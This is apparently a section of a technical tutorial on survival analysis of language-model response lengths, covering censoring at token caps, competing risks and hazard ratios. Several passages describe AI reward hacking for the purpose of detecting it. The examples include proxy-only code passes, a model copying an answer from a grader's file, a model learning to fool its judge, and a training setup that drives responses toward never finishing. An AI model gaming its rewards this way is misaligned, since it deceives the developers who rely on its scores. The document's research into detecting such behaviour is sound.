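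| | Reference | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share cut off | 20% | 40% |
| Mean of completed responses | 187.5 | 133.3 |
| Restricted mean up to 300 tokens | 210 | 200 |
| True mean | 220 | 220 |

The tuned and reference checkpoints have the same true mean response length. Averaging only the completed responses makes it look as if tuning shortened them by 54 tokens, or 29%, because the cap removed twice as many long responses from the tuned checkpoint's average as from the reference's.

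The restricted mean counts each response only up to a fixed position $\tau$:

$$E[\min(T,\tau)] = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} S(t).$$

The restricted mean is the area under the survival curve up to $\tau$, so it requires no assumption about what happens later. It still differs by 10 tokens here because the tuned checkpoint does write less within the first 300 positions, though it makes up for this afterwards. The result also depends on $\tau$. With $\tau$ set to 200 tokens, the means are 170 and 150. An analyst should therefore fix $\tau$ before looking at the results and always report it.

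The cap does not change the hazards in the first three bands of the example, as long as the censored responses stay in the count of those still running. If they are dropped, the tuned checkpoint's hazard between 101 and 200 tokens appears to be 78% of the reference's, when it is actually 43%. Between 201 and 300 tokens, the two hazards appear equal, although the tuned checkpoint's is actually half the reference's.

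Averaging only the completed responses can also hide a large change in length. *GlyphBench* (2026), which provides tasks for training language models with reinforcement learning, reports results on separate reasoning problems under a 32K-token cap. After training, the share of responses cut off fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the mean length of all responses fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. If each cut-off response counts as 32,768 tokens, these figures imply that the mean for completed responses fell only from about 6,100 to 5,900.

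Comparisons between base and fine-tuned models carry the same risk on a smaller scale. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, the limit cut off up to 4.32% of the base models' responses and almost none of the fine-tuned models' responses. Dropping the cut-off responses would lower the average length only for the base models.

### How cut-off responses change training

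During reinforcement learning, the cap affects both how the model learns to stop and how developers measure its stopping. A response cut off before its final answer normally fails the verifier, even if its reasoning was sound. GRPO then makes all the response's tokens less likely, including those the model chose when it could have stopped. This tends to raise the termination hazard.

*PAEC* (2026), which used a cap of 3,072 tokens, describes cutting responses off at the limit as an implicit selection pressure against very long ones. The share of its responses that were cut off was fairly high at the start of training and fell quickly. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 30% of responses exceeded an 8K cap at first. The average response shrank from more than 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 over roughly 600 training steps, which the paper attributes to the cap.

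Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 48.4% to 44.6% during the 8K stage. But when training continued under a 16K cap, accuracy reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the 8K cap had taught the model to reason more compactly. A higher hazard early in training may therefore come from the cap, which may even help the model later.

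Developers have tried several ways to soften the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, tested overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* then added a penalty that grows gradually with length $|y|$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

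A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens nets 0.5 after the length penalty. With filtering and one other change already in place, adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The penalty gives the model an incentive to finish soon after token 16,384, so a rise in the hazard there would be an effect the developers intended.

Filtering out cut-off responses removes the pressure to finish before the cap, but its effect on length varies. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code and found that responses grew towards the cap faster when more cut-off responses were filtered, though filtering 30% of the eligible ones had nearly the same effect as filtering all of them. On mathematics, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, found that filtering led to longer responses under a 20K cap but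 shorter ones under an 8K cap.

*Part I* also reports that without filtering, a growing share of the cut-off responses were stuck repeating themselves. It interprets this as a sign that penalties had damaged the model's handling of EOS. But the share could also have grown because the penalties eliminated the other long responses and left the repetitive ones. Counting the repetitive responses per prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

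The value of filtering seems to depend on how many sound responses the cap cuts off. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, filtering helped clearly at 8K, helped a little at 16K, and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without filtering wrote more concisely and scored about one percentage point higher on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Filtering out cut-off responses can also teach a model not to finish. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. The language model, called the actor, learns from the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 coding problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off responses from both the actor's and the critic's updates, the share of responses cut off approached 100%. The average reward of completed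 responses rose, while the average over all responses stayed low.

A critic that learns only from completed responses predicts their average reward. Training then makes completed responses that score below this average less likely, but it doesn't penalize responses that never finish. Zhou and colleagues proved that, with an accurate critic and each response treated as a single action, training maximizes $E[R \mid \text{completed}]$ instead of $E[R]$. Suppose a model completes 90% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5, and the rest receive zero reward. If it changes to completing 10% with an average of 0.8, $E[R \mid \text{completed}]$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while $E[R]$ falls from 0.45 to 0.08.

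Letting the critic learn from all responses, and filtering only the actor's updates, adds a term to the update:

$$\bigl(E[R \mid \text{completed}] - E[R]\bigr)\,\nabla \log P(\text{completed}).$$

It pushes the model to finish whenever completed responses earn more on average than those cut off. In the coding experiment, this gave the highest overall reward of the three filtering strategies, but training was still unstable, and two of three such runs collapsed in a later test. Truncation also rose in a mathematics experiment with an 8,192-token cap when Zhou and colleagues filtered both.

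GRPO has no critic, but the group's average reward serves the same purpose. The problem should therefore also arise in any version of GRPO that excludes cut-off responses from that average, though Zhou and colleagues tested only PPO.

The *EasyPPO* result comes close to reward hacking, with the reward of completed responses as the proxy and the reward of all responses as the true reward. Judged only by its completed responses, the model would have appeared to be improving. The termination hazard must also have fallen sharply, since almost no responses ended before the cap.

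### What to log

Lengths recorded during training are often a poor basis for comparing checkpoints, because the length cap may change from stage to stage. Some systems also pause long responses. According to Gholipour and colleagues, Kimi k1.5 stores an unfinished response and continues it in a later training step, so different checkpoints can write parts of the same text. The comparison is cleaner if each saved checkpoint answers the same prompts from scratch, under one cap.

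The log for each checkpoint should then contain the cap, the share of responses cut off and the restricted mean with its $\tau$. Training software already records much of this. Hugging Face's trainer reports the mean length of all responses, which is the restricted mean at the cap if all responses had the same cap. It also reports the mean length of responses that ended with EOS, which is the misleading average from the example above.

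Verma also recommends recording the median and high percentiles of response length, recording the engine's stopping conditions, and raising the cap on a separate sample of problems until it cuts off almost no responses. Models that reason before answering need separate token counts for the reasoning and the answer. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, a 256-token cap cut off every response during the reasoning, so the average answer length was zero tokens.

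If two checkpoints have already run under different caps, their restricted means can be compared only up to the lower cap. Computing those means requires each response's length and whether it ended in EOS, so developers should save this data as well as the averages.

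## Different ways for a response to end

The termination hazard treats all endings alike. A correct solution, a wrong guess and a refusal that all end at token 80 add equally to the hazard at that token. Treating the different endings as competing risks distinguishes them. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that rules out the event of interest. For example, a response that has ended in a refusal can no longer end in a correct answer.

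### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

Let $J$ be the ending type of a response. The cause-specific hazard of type $j$ is the probability that a response ends at position $t$ in that way, given that it has not yet ended in any way:

$$h_j(t) = P(T = t,\, J = j \mid T \ge t).$$

To estimate it, an analyst divides the number of type-$j$ endings at position $t$ by the number of all responses still running. Each response ends in only one way, so the cause-specific hazards add up to the total:

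$$h(t) = \sum_j h_j(t).$$

The cumulative incidence of type $j$ is the probability that a response has ended in that way by position $t$:

$$F_j(t) = P(T \le t,\, J = j) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} S(i-1)\,h_j(i).$$

The factor $S(i-1)$ is there because a response can end correctly at position $i$ only if it has not already ended. The cumulative incidence of each type of ending therefore depends on the hazards of all the others. At any position, the cumulative incidences and the survival function add to 1.

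Suppose a model gives 100 responses. It refuses 40 prompts at token 30, and the other 60 responses end at token 200, half of them correct and half wrong. The cumulative incidence of correct answers is 30%. An analyst interested only in correct answers might treat every other ending as censored and apply the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At token 200, 30 of the 60 remaining responses end correctly, so the estimate is 50%. The same method gives 50% for wrong answers and 40% for refusals, so the three estimates add up to 140%.

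The estimate is too high because Kaplan–Meier assumes that the 40 refused responses would have continued like the other 60, so it gives the estimate for a model that can't refuse. In a study of patients hospitalized with heart failure, Austin and colleagues estimated the five-year risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0% with Kaplan–Meier and 36.8% with the cumulative incidence function.

Calling the refusals censored rather than ended makes the probability wrong but doesn't change the cause-specific hazard. The hazard of a correct answer at token 200 is 30 out of 60 either way, because the 60 excludes the refusals in both cases.

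The cumulative incidence of one ending can also change when its own hazard does not. Suppose fine-tuning removes the refusals, and the 40 prompts that were refused now get answers at token 200, half of them correct. The hazard of a correct answer at that token is still one half, but the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 50%. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling* calls this an indirect effect, in which a factor can make one event more likely by lowering the hazards of competing events.

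The statisticians Fine and Gray introduced the subdistribution hazard, which follows the cumulative incidence directly. It keeps a response in the denominator after the response has ended in a competing way. In the example, it is 30 out of 100 before the change and 50 out of 100 after it, while the cause-specific hazard stays at one half. In the heart-failure study, patients with cancer had a subdistribution hazard of cardiac death 0.82 times that of other patients, but their cause-specific hazard was 0.96 times as high, which Austin and colleagues read as no association. Cancer patients died of heart disease less often, apparently because many died of something else first. The subdistribution hazard suits predictions of how often something will happen, but the cause-specific hazard is better for finding where a model's stopping behavior changed, because a change in refusals doesn't automatically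 alter the hazard of correct answers.

### Correct, wrong and unfinished answers

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* applies competing risks to language models. Its statistical model, CRATER, covers 2,787 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Ten configurations of Qwen and Gemma models each answered every problem ten times, for 278,700 responses in total. Thinking mode was off, and each response was capped at 4,096 tokens. A program compared each final answer with the reference solution, and a response that reached the cap counted as unfinished.

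One problem is to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. One response from Qwen3-8B found it in 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the token cap.

The outcomes on the 1,387 problems held back for evaluation differ greatly between configurations:

| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean tokens |
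|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 532 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma4 31B wrote responses of similar average length, but Qwen2.5 was wrong about nine times as often. Accuracy among completed responses is also misleading. It is about 98% for both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma4 31B, because it leaves out the tenth of Qwen3.5's responses that never reached an answer.

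CRATER gives each configuration $m$ a hazard for correct endings and another for wrong ones:

$$h_k(s \mid x, m) = \exp\bigl\{x^\top \beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\bigr\}.$$

Here $s$ is the position as a fraction of the cap, and $x$ holds ten numbers computed from the problem's text, four chosen to separate difficulty levels and six to separate subjects. The coefficients $\beta_k$ measure how these numbers affect each type of ending. The curve $\alpha_{km}(s)$ lets the hazard rise and fall along the response. CRATER treats position as continuous, so its hazards are rates, but they play the same role as the probabilities above.

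In all ten configurations, the hazard of a correct ending rose early and then fell. In some, including both Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the hazard of a wrong ending eventually overtook it, so a response that stops after that point is more likely to be wrong than right. The fitted curves hold the ten features at their average values, but those features can't capture everything that makes a problem hard. Some of the fall in the hazard of a correct ending may therefore come from easier problems finishing first.

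The first difficulty feature has a coefficient of −0.674 for correct endings and −0.073 for wrong ones. Exponentiating a coefficient gives a hazard ratio, which here compares two problems rather than two checkpoints. If one problem scores a standard deviation higher on this feature than another, its hazard of a correct ending is $e^{-0.674} = 0.51$ times as high at every position, and its hazard of a wrong ending is $e^{-0.073} = 0.93$ times as high. The second ratio is barely distinguishable from 1, given the uncertainty in the estimate.

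So a model facing what is presumably a harder problem reaches the right answer at half the rate and gives wrong answers at almost the same rate. A larger share of its answers will still be wrong, because it takes longer to reach the correct answer and more often gives a wrong one first. For example, with constant hazards of 0.004 for correct endings and 0.001 for wrong ones, 20% of answers are wrong and the mean length is 200 tokens. Applying the two ratios raises these figures to 31% and 337 tokens.

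Other studies have also found that responses that end late are more often wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer in nearly all the models it tested, even at lengths well below the limit. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. It was right in 88% of the responses that finished within 2,000 tokens, but in only 0.6% of those that ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. A detector has to allow for this relationship between length and correctness, since it appears even in models that nobody suspects of reward hacking.

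CRATER's predictions were evaluated with the integrated Brier score (lower is better), which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes over all budgets up to the cap.

| Version of the model | Score on evaluation problems |
|---|---|
| Full CRATER | 0.0910 |
| Hazards constant along the response | 0.0939 |
| No information about the problem | 0.0973 |
| Neither | 0.0996 |

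Timing improved the score by only 3.0%, about half as much as information about the problem did. It mattered more for predicting whether at least one of ten attempts would succeed within a small budget. At 128 tokens, the observed rate was 0.4%, while CRATER predicted 1.4% and the constant-hazard version predicted 8.0%, both after the same calibration. At the full cap, the constant-hazard version's prediction was slightly closer to the observed rate than CRATER's.

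The fit was also worse within difficulty levels than overall. For the two Gemma models examined in detail, correct answers to the easiest problems came sooner than predicted at first, and those to the hardest came later. A curve that fits the average response can therefore mispredict when responses to particular kinds of problem end.

CRATER is designed to choose which model should answer a problem and how many tokens to allow. Under one set of assumed prices, it cut costs by 53% compared with always using Gemma4 31B, while correct answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. It was not built to detect reward hacking. It compares different models rather than checkpoints from one training run, and it counts a right answer reached by a shortcut as correct.

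### Ending types for detecting reward hacking

To look for reward hacking, an analyst needs ending types that separate the proxy reward from the true reward. For a model trained to write code that passes visible tests, they could be:

| Ending type | Proxy reward | True reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass | Yes | Yes | A program that works |
| Proxy-only pass | Yes | No | A program that handles only the visible test cases |
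| Failure | No | No | A program that fails the visible tests |
| Refusal | Usually no | Usually no | An explanation of why the model won't write the program |

Proxy-only passes take different forms under other rewards. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists AI judges that accept meaningless symbols or generic opening phrases, and verifiers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. It also reports that two verifier repairs that remove the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart after training. It therefore seems worth recording which loophole each response used.

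The analyst should decide how to classify some cases before seeing the results. A correct program that the tests wrongly reject fits none of the four types and may need its own. A reward model gives a score instead of a pass, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. A copied but correct answer, like the one o3 took from the grader's file, counts as a true pass if the developers wanted only the answer, but not if they wanted the model to work it out.

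A model that reasons before answering first closes its reasoning and then ends its answer. The token that closes the reasoning doesn't compete with EOS, because the answer still follows. These responses call for a multi-state model with reasoning and answering states. It has one hazard for closing the reasoning, counted from the first token, and another for EOS, counted from the start of the answer. If a model learns to skip its reasoning and pad its answer, the first hazard rises and the second falls. A single hazard for the whole response could miss both changes.

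Repetition loops also fit a multi-state model. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) contrasts competing risks with illness–death models, in which a person may become ill before dying and the illness changes the risk of death. A loop is like an illness that makes ending less likely. Pipis and colleagues found that the longer a model repeats, the more confident it becomes in continuing the repetition. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), models enter loops after their reasoning reaches an impasse, and the change in their internal state has a clear boundary.

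Loops can lower the total hazard even if nothing else about stopping has changed. Suppose ordinary responses have a hazard of 0.01 late in the text and looping ones have a hazard of zero. If half of the responses still running are looping, the total hazard is 0.005. The share that loops depends on problem difficulty. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest competition problems Pipis and colleagues used and in 13% of its responses to the easiest.

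An analyst can flag loops with the 20-repetition rule described earlier and estimate separate hazards for looping and ordinary responses. A response should count as looping only from its twentieth repetition onward. If the analyst dated the loop back to its first repetition, the looping group would include only responses that lasted through the next 19, so its estimated hazard would be too low.

### One total hazard with two explanations

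In the example of two checkpoints with the same mean length, the tuned checkpoint's hazard in the first 100 tokens was 0.30, against 0.10 for the reference. Suppose that every response that ends in this band passes the proxy. Of the reference checkpoint's 100 endings, 90 are true passes and 10 are proxy-only. The tuned checkpoint's 300 endings could divide in very different ways:

| First 100 tokens, 1,000 responses | Reference | Tuned, if hacking | Tuned, if improved |
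|---|---|---|---|
| True passes | 90 | 90 | 280 |
| Proxy-only passes | 10 | 210 | 20 |
| Hazard of a true pass | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Hazard of a proxy-only pass | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Total hazard | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the model is hacking, all 200 extra early endings are responses that earn reward without meeting the true standard. If the model has improved, 190 of them are good answers reached sooner. Proxy-only passes still double in that case, from 10 to 20, but their share of early endings falls from 10% to 7%.

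No statistic based on length alone can separate these two cases, because the lengths are the same in both.

The first band also does not show whether the model has become worse overall. Most of the extra early responses would presumably have run longer at the reference checkpoint, and some of those would have ended in true passes. The cumulative incidence of true passes at 400 tokens, by which point every response has ended, shows whether their total has fallen.

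### Labeling the endings

The main weakness of using ending types for detection is circularity. The table requires someone to decide which passes are proxy-only, and anyone who can do that for every response has already detected the hack. Counting the proxy-only passes at each checkpoint would then be enough, without estimating any hazards.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the true reward of every response is known exactly. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. The policies cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out which features mattered. The proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra ones.

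After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The exact score exposed the hack immediately, but Arunkumar and colleagues describe the word counts as unremarkable. They did not estimate termination hazards, so the lengths could still have changed in ways an average doesn't show.

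Another way to get reliable labels is to plant the loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known loopholes to existing tasks, such as a hidden solution file, and a program flags every agent that opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for tasks in a command-line terminal. Researchers could use these tasks to test whether hazards respond to hacking, because the right labels are known. This method can't label hacks that use loopholes the designers didn't think of.

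Outside such settings, developers need a better but more expensive judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI verifier supplied the training reward, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. But the panel used the same list of criteria as the training verifier, so it would not catch a model that exploited a gap in the list.

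Judges also make mistakes, and these distort the hazards in a predictable way. Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data*, studied HIV patients in East Africa whose deaths often went unreported, so that the records showed them only as having dropped out of care. The observed hazard of each recorded type is then a mixture of the true hazards:

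$$h_j^*(t) = \sum_k \pi_{jk}\,h_k(t),$$

where $\pi_{jk}$ is the probability that an ending of true type $k$ gets the label $j$. (In their full model, it may also depend on time and on the patient.)

Suppose a judge recognizes 80% of proxy-only passes and wrongly flags 5% of true passes. In the hacking case, it would flag about 172 of the 300 early endings. In the improved case, it would flag 30, including 14 true passes. The two cases would still be easy to tell apart, but the judge's count in the improved case would be 2.4 times its count for the reference, even though the true count only doubled.

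If the labels' error rates are known, an analyst can recover the true hazards. The method of Balanos and colleagues does this when the labels are right more than half the time for every type. It takes the error rates from a separate study and assumes they also apply to the new data. That assumption is risky here because training may have taught the tuned checkpoint to write text that fools the judge. Error rates measured on the reference checkpoint would then be too low for the tuned one.

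### What timing adds to a small audit

Developers can often check a small sample of responses carefully. The East African researchers could similarly trace only some of the patients who had stopped coming to the clinic. Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2018), in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*, used the traced patients to estimate the probability of each outcome from the time of the event and other recorded facts. They then gave every untraced patient a fractional outcome, such as 0.7 of a death and 0.3 of a dropout.

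The same approach would work for responses. If an auditor checks a random 30 of the tuned checkpoint's 300 early endings and finds 21 proxy-only passes, the estimated total for the band is 210, with a standard error of about 25. The estimated hazard of a proxy-only pass is then 0.21, even though 270 of the early endings have no label.

Auditors can also use the timing of endings to choose which responses to check. An audit of 30 responses drawn from all 1,000 would include about nine early endings, about six of them proxy-only passes. If the auditor draws all 30 from the band where the total hazard tripled, the expected number of proxy-only passes is 21. The method of Bakoyannis and colleagues permits this targeting as long as the choice of responses depends only on recorded facts, such as length, and not on the unknown ending type. The auditor should still draw some responses from the other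 bands, because a hack that leaves the hazard unchanged would otherwise go unnoticed.

Length is useful for filling in labels only if it is related to ending type. Sreedevi, Sudheesh and Dewan (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Test for Independence of Time to Failure*, state that length and ending type are independent if and only if the cause-specific hazards are proportional to one another. For example, if one ending in ten is proxy-only in every length band, knowing a response's length doesn't help to label it. The paper also provides a test of independence, which an auditor could apply to the labeled responses before relying on length.

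An analyst has to re-estimate the relationship between length and type for each checkpoint. At the reference checkpoint, 10% of early endings are proxy-only. An analyst who applied that rate to the tuned checkpoint's 300 early endings would expect 30 proxy-only passes, whether the true number was 20 or 210. The total hazard is easy to compute for every checkpoint, and a sudden change in it is a reason to run a new audit, but the analyst can't use the old labels to explain the change.

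## Comparing checkpoints with hazard ratios

To decide whether a change in the total hazard justifies an audit, an analyst has to know how large the change is, where in the response it occurred and whether chance could explain it. The usual measure of its size is the hazard ratio, which is the termination hazard of the tuned checkpoint divided by that of the reference checkpoint. If the ratio is 2 at some position, a tuned response that has reached that position is twice as likely to end there as a reference response that has also reached it.

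### The Cox model and its discrete-time form

The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio is the same at every position:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

Here $x$ is 1 for the tuned checkpoint and 0 for the reference. The baseline $h_0(t)$ is the reference checkpoint's hazard, which can have any shape, and $r = e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio.

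The model can estimate $r$ without estimating the baseline. Suppose one response ends at position $t$, when $n_R$ reference responses and $n_T$ tuned responses are still running. The probability that the one that ends is a tuned response is

$$\frac{r\,h_0(t)\,n_T}{h_0(t)\,n_R + r\,h_0(t)\,n_T} = \frac{r\,n_T}{n_R + r\,n_T}.$$

The baseline hazard cancels out of these probabilities. Their product over all endings is the partial likelihood, and the estimate of $r$ is the value that maximizes it.

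Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts, since otherwise the hazard ratio could come from a difference in the prompts. A stratified Cox model gives each prompt its own baseline, so it compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. If each checkpoint answers each prompt once, the estimated hazard ratio is the number of prompts where the tuned response is shorter divided by the number where it is longer. If the tuned response is shorter on 120 of 200 prompts and longer on 80, the hazard ratio is 120/80, or 1.5.

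An ordinary logistic regression gives nearly the same result and suits tokens better, because positions are whole numbers. The data contain one row for every position that each response reaches. A 300-token response contributes 299 rows marked 0 and a last row marked 1, while a response that hits the cap contributes only zeros. The model is

$$\log\frac{h(t \mid x)}{1-h(t \mid x)} = \alpha_t + \beta x,$$

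with a separate $\alpha_t$ for each position or band of positions. To study one ending type, the analyst marks only endings of that type with a 1, and the regression then compares cause-specific hazards.

In this version $e^\beta$ is an odds ratio, not a hazard ratio. The two are nearly equal at single tokens. For example, if the hazard rises from 0.005 to 0.010, the hazard ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.01. The difference is larger in wide bands, where a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 gives a hazard ratio of 3.0 but an odds ratio of 3.9.

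*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fitted this regression to 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test for AI agents. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Giving an agent a child persona instead of an adult one multiplied its odds of stopping at each step by 8.65.

Ordinary software calculates standard errors as if all responses were independent, but responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. One remedy is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keep every response to each drawn prompt from both checkpoints, refit the model, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates shows the uncertainty. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses standard errors that allow for a similar correlation between turns of the same conversation.

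### Crossing hazards

The two checkpoints in the earlier example have the same mean length, but their hazard ratio differs greatly from band to band. The intervals below treat the responses as independent.

| Tokens | Reference hazard | Tuned hazard | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 (2.4–3.7) |
| 101–200 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.43 (0.35–0.53) |
| 201–300 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
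| 301–400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A log-rank test, the standard way to compare two survival curves, combines these bands. It counts how many endings each checkpoint would have had if both had shared the same hazard in every band. For the tuned checkpoint, the expected numbers are 200, 175, 300 and 400, or 1,075 in total, against 1,000 actual endings. For the reference, 925 endings were expected and 1,000 occurred. The overall ratio is therefore

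$$\frac{1000/1075}{1000/925} = 0.86,$$

and a Cox model with a single ratio gives about the same figure.

Tuning tripled the hazard in the first 100 tokens and left the mean length unchanged. However, an analyst who looked only at this test would confidently conclude that tuning had made the model slower to stop, because the result is about five standard errors from no difference.

Giving each band its own coefficient in the regression avoids the problem. Corro, in *Determining the Change in Mean Duration*, did this for insurance claims by injured workers, some of which their employers had referred to an outside administrator. Referral multiplied the hazard of a claim being settled by 1.42 in the first six months, by 1.20 in the next six and by 1.12 after a year. Corro then used a hazard model to estimate that the referred claims would have lasted a mean of 0.83 years without referral, instead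 of 0.74. An analyst can likewise convert hazard ratios for responses into a change in mean length, which is easier to relate to cost.

Analysts often check the proportional hazards assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. For each ending, they take 1 if the response came from the tuned checkpoint and 0 otherwise, then subtract the fitted model's probability that it came from the tuned checkpoint. If these differences follow a trend along the response, the hazard ratio is not constant. In the example, a constant ratio of 0.86 predicts that the tuned checkpoint produces about 46% of endings in the first band and 40% in the second. The true shares are 75% and 25%.

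The proportional hazards assumption failed in Li and colleagues' study of nine language models. A user sent each model up to eight follow-up messages pressing it to abandon a correct answer, and the event was the model's first wrong answer. Large shifts in meaning from one user message to the next raised the risk, but the size of the increase varied over the conversation. Li and colleagues got better predictions from accelerated failure time models, in which a covariate stretches or compresses the time to an event instead of multiplying the hazard. These models had integrated Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models.

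That gap is probably too large for the proportional hazards assumption alone to explain. The Cox predictions scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. An accelerated failure time model would not fit the example above either, because it assumes that tuning multiplies every percentile of length by the same factor, and here the 25th percentile fell while the 75th rose.

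*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has a related difficulty. Its regression gives every model the same hazard curve, shifted up or down, but the models' actual curves had three shapes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was nearly flat, GPT-OSS-20B mostly stopped early, and Llama-3.1-8B had one peak early and another late. The odds ratio of 8.65 for the child persona is an average over all three shapes.

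The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Mats Stensrud argue that researchers should stop testing for proportional hazards because it is pointless. An estrogen trial covered by *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer* shows part of the problem. The hazard ratio for liver cancer was 1.52 during treatment and 0.63 afterwards, yet the test found no evidence against a constant ratio ($p = 0.40$). There were so few cancers that the ratio during treatment could have been anywhere from 0.25 to 9.09.

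With language models, the opposite is more likely. An analyst who samples 100,000 responses will probably reject proportional hazards because of differences too small to matter. Plotting the hazard ratio by position, with its interval, seems more useful than a yes-or-no test.

### Selection among the responses still running

Hazard ratios for separate positions also have a weakness, because the responses that reach late positions are a selected group, and fine-tuning can change which responses reach them.

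Suppose half of the prompts call for short answers, with a constant hazard of 0.02, and half call for long answers, with a constant hazard of 0.002. Tuning halves both hazards, so the true ratio is 0.50 for every prompt at every position. An analyst who pools the prompts gets the following results:

| Position | Reference hazard | Tuned hazard | Pooled ratio | Short-answer prompts among running responses: reference | Tuned |
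|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0055 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.0072 | 0.0045 | 0.62 | 29% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0036 | 0.79 | 14% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.92 | 3% | 14% |
| 400 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.61 | 0.1% | 3% |

By token 200, the reference checkpoint has finished nearly all of its short answers, but the tuned checkpoint, which stops at half the rate, is still writing many of them. Short answers have a higher hazard, so they raise the tuned checkpoint's average hazard and hide most of the effect of tuning. Later the tuned checkpoint finishes its short answers too, and the pooled ratio falls back towards 0.50.

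Selection alone can make pooled hazards cross. If the long answers had a hazard of 0.0002, the tuned checkpoint would appear 2.3 times as likely to stop at token 300 in the pooled data, even though tuning had halved the hazard for every prompt.

Hernán drew wide attention to this problem in a 2010 commentary, *The hazards of hazard ratios*. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that randomization makes treatment independent of patients' other risk factors at the start of a trial, but the two become related among those who survive to a later time. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, give an example much like the one above. A cancer treatment halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for those without, but the hazard ratio for all patients together moves away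 from 0.5.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in medicine. Hernán's example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of the same size, with the same number of events and a hidden factor that raised some women's risk 25-fold. The late hazard ratio never fell as low as 0.70 in these simulations. They suggest that other causes contributed to the fall in the real trial, such as 42% of women stopping the treatment.

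More generally, Abrahamowicz and colleagues found that the bias is small if the hidden factor is weak or if few people have the event. When fewer than 15% had the event, even a hidden factor that made a tenfold difference in risk reduced the yearly log hazard ratios by at most 18%.

Neither condition is likely to hold for language models. Nearly every response ends, and the hazard for a ten-token answer can easily be 100 times that for a 1,000-token essay. The most relevant simulation is therefore the one in which about 80% of patients had the event and half of them had a tenfold risk. In that simulation, the log hazard ratio was too small by 60% in the second year, 73% in the fourth and 15% in the tenth, so the error rose and then fell, as it does in the table.

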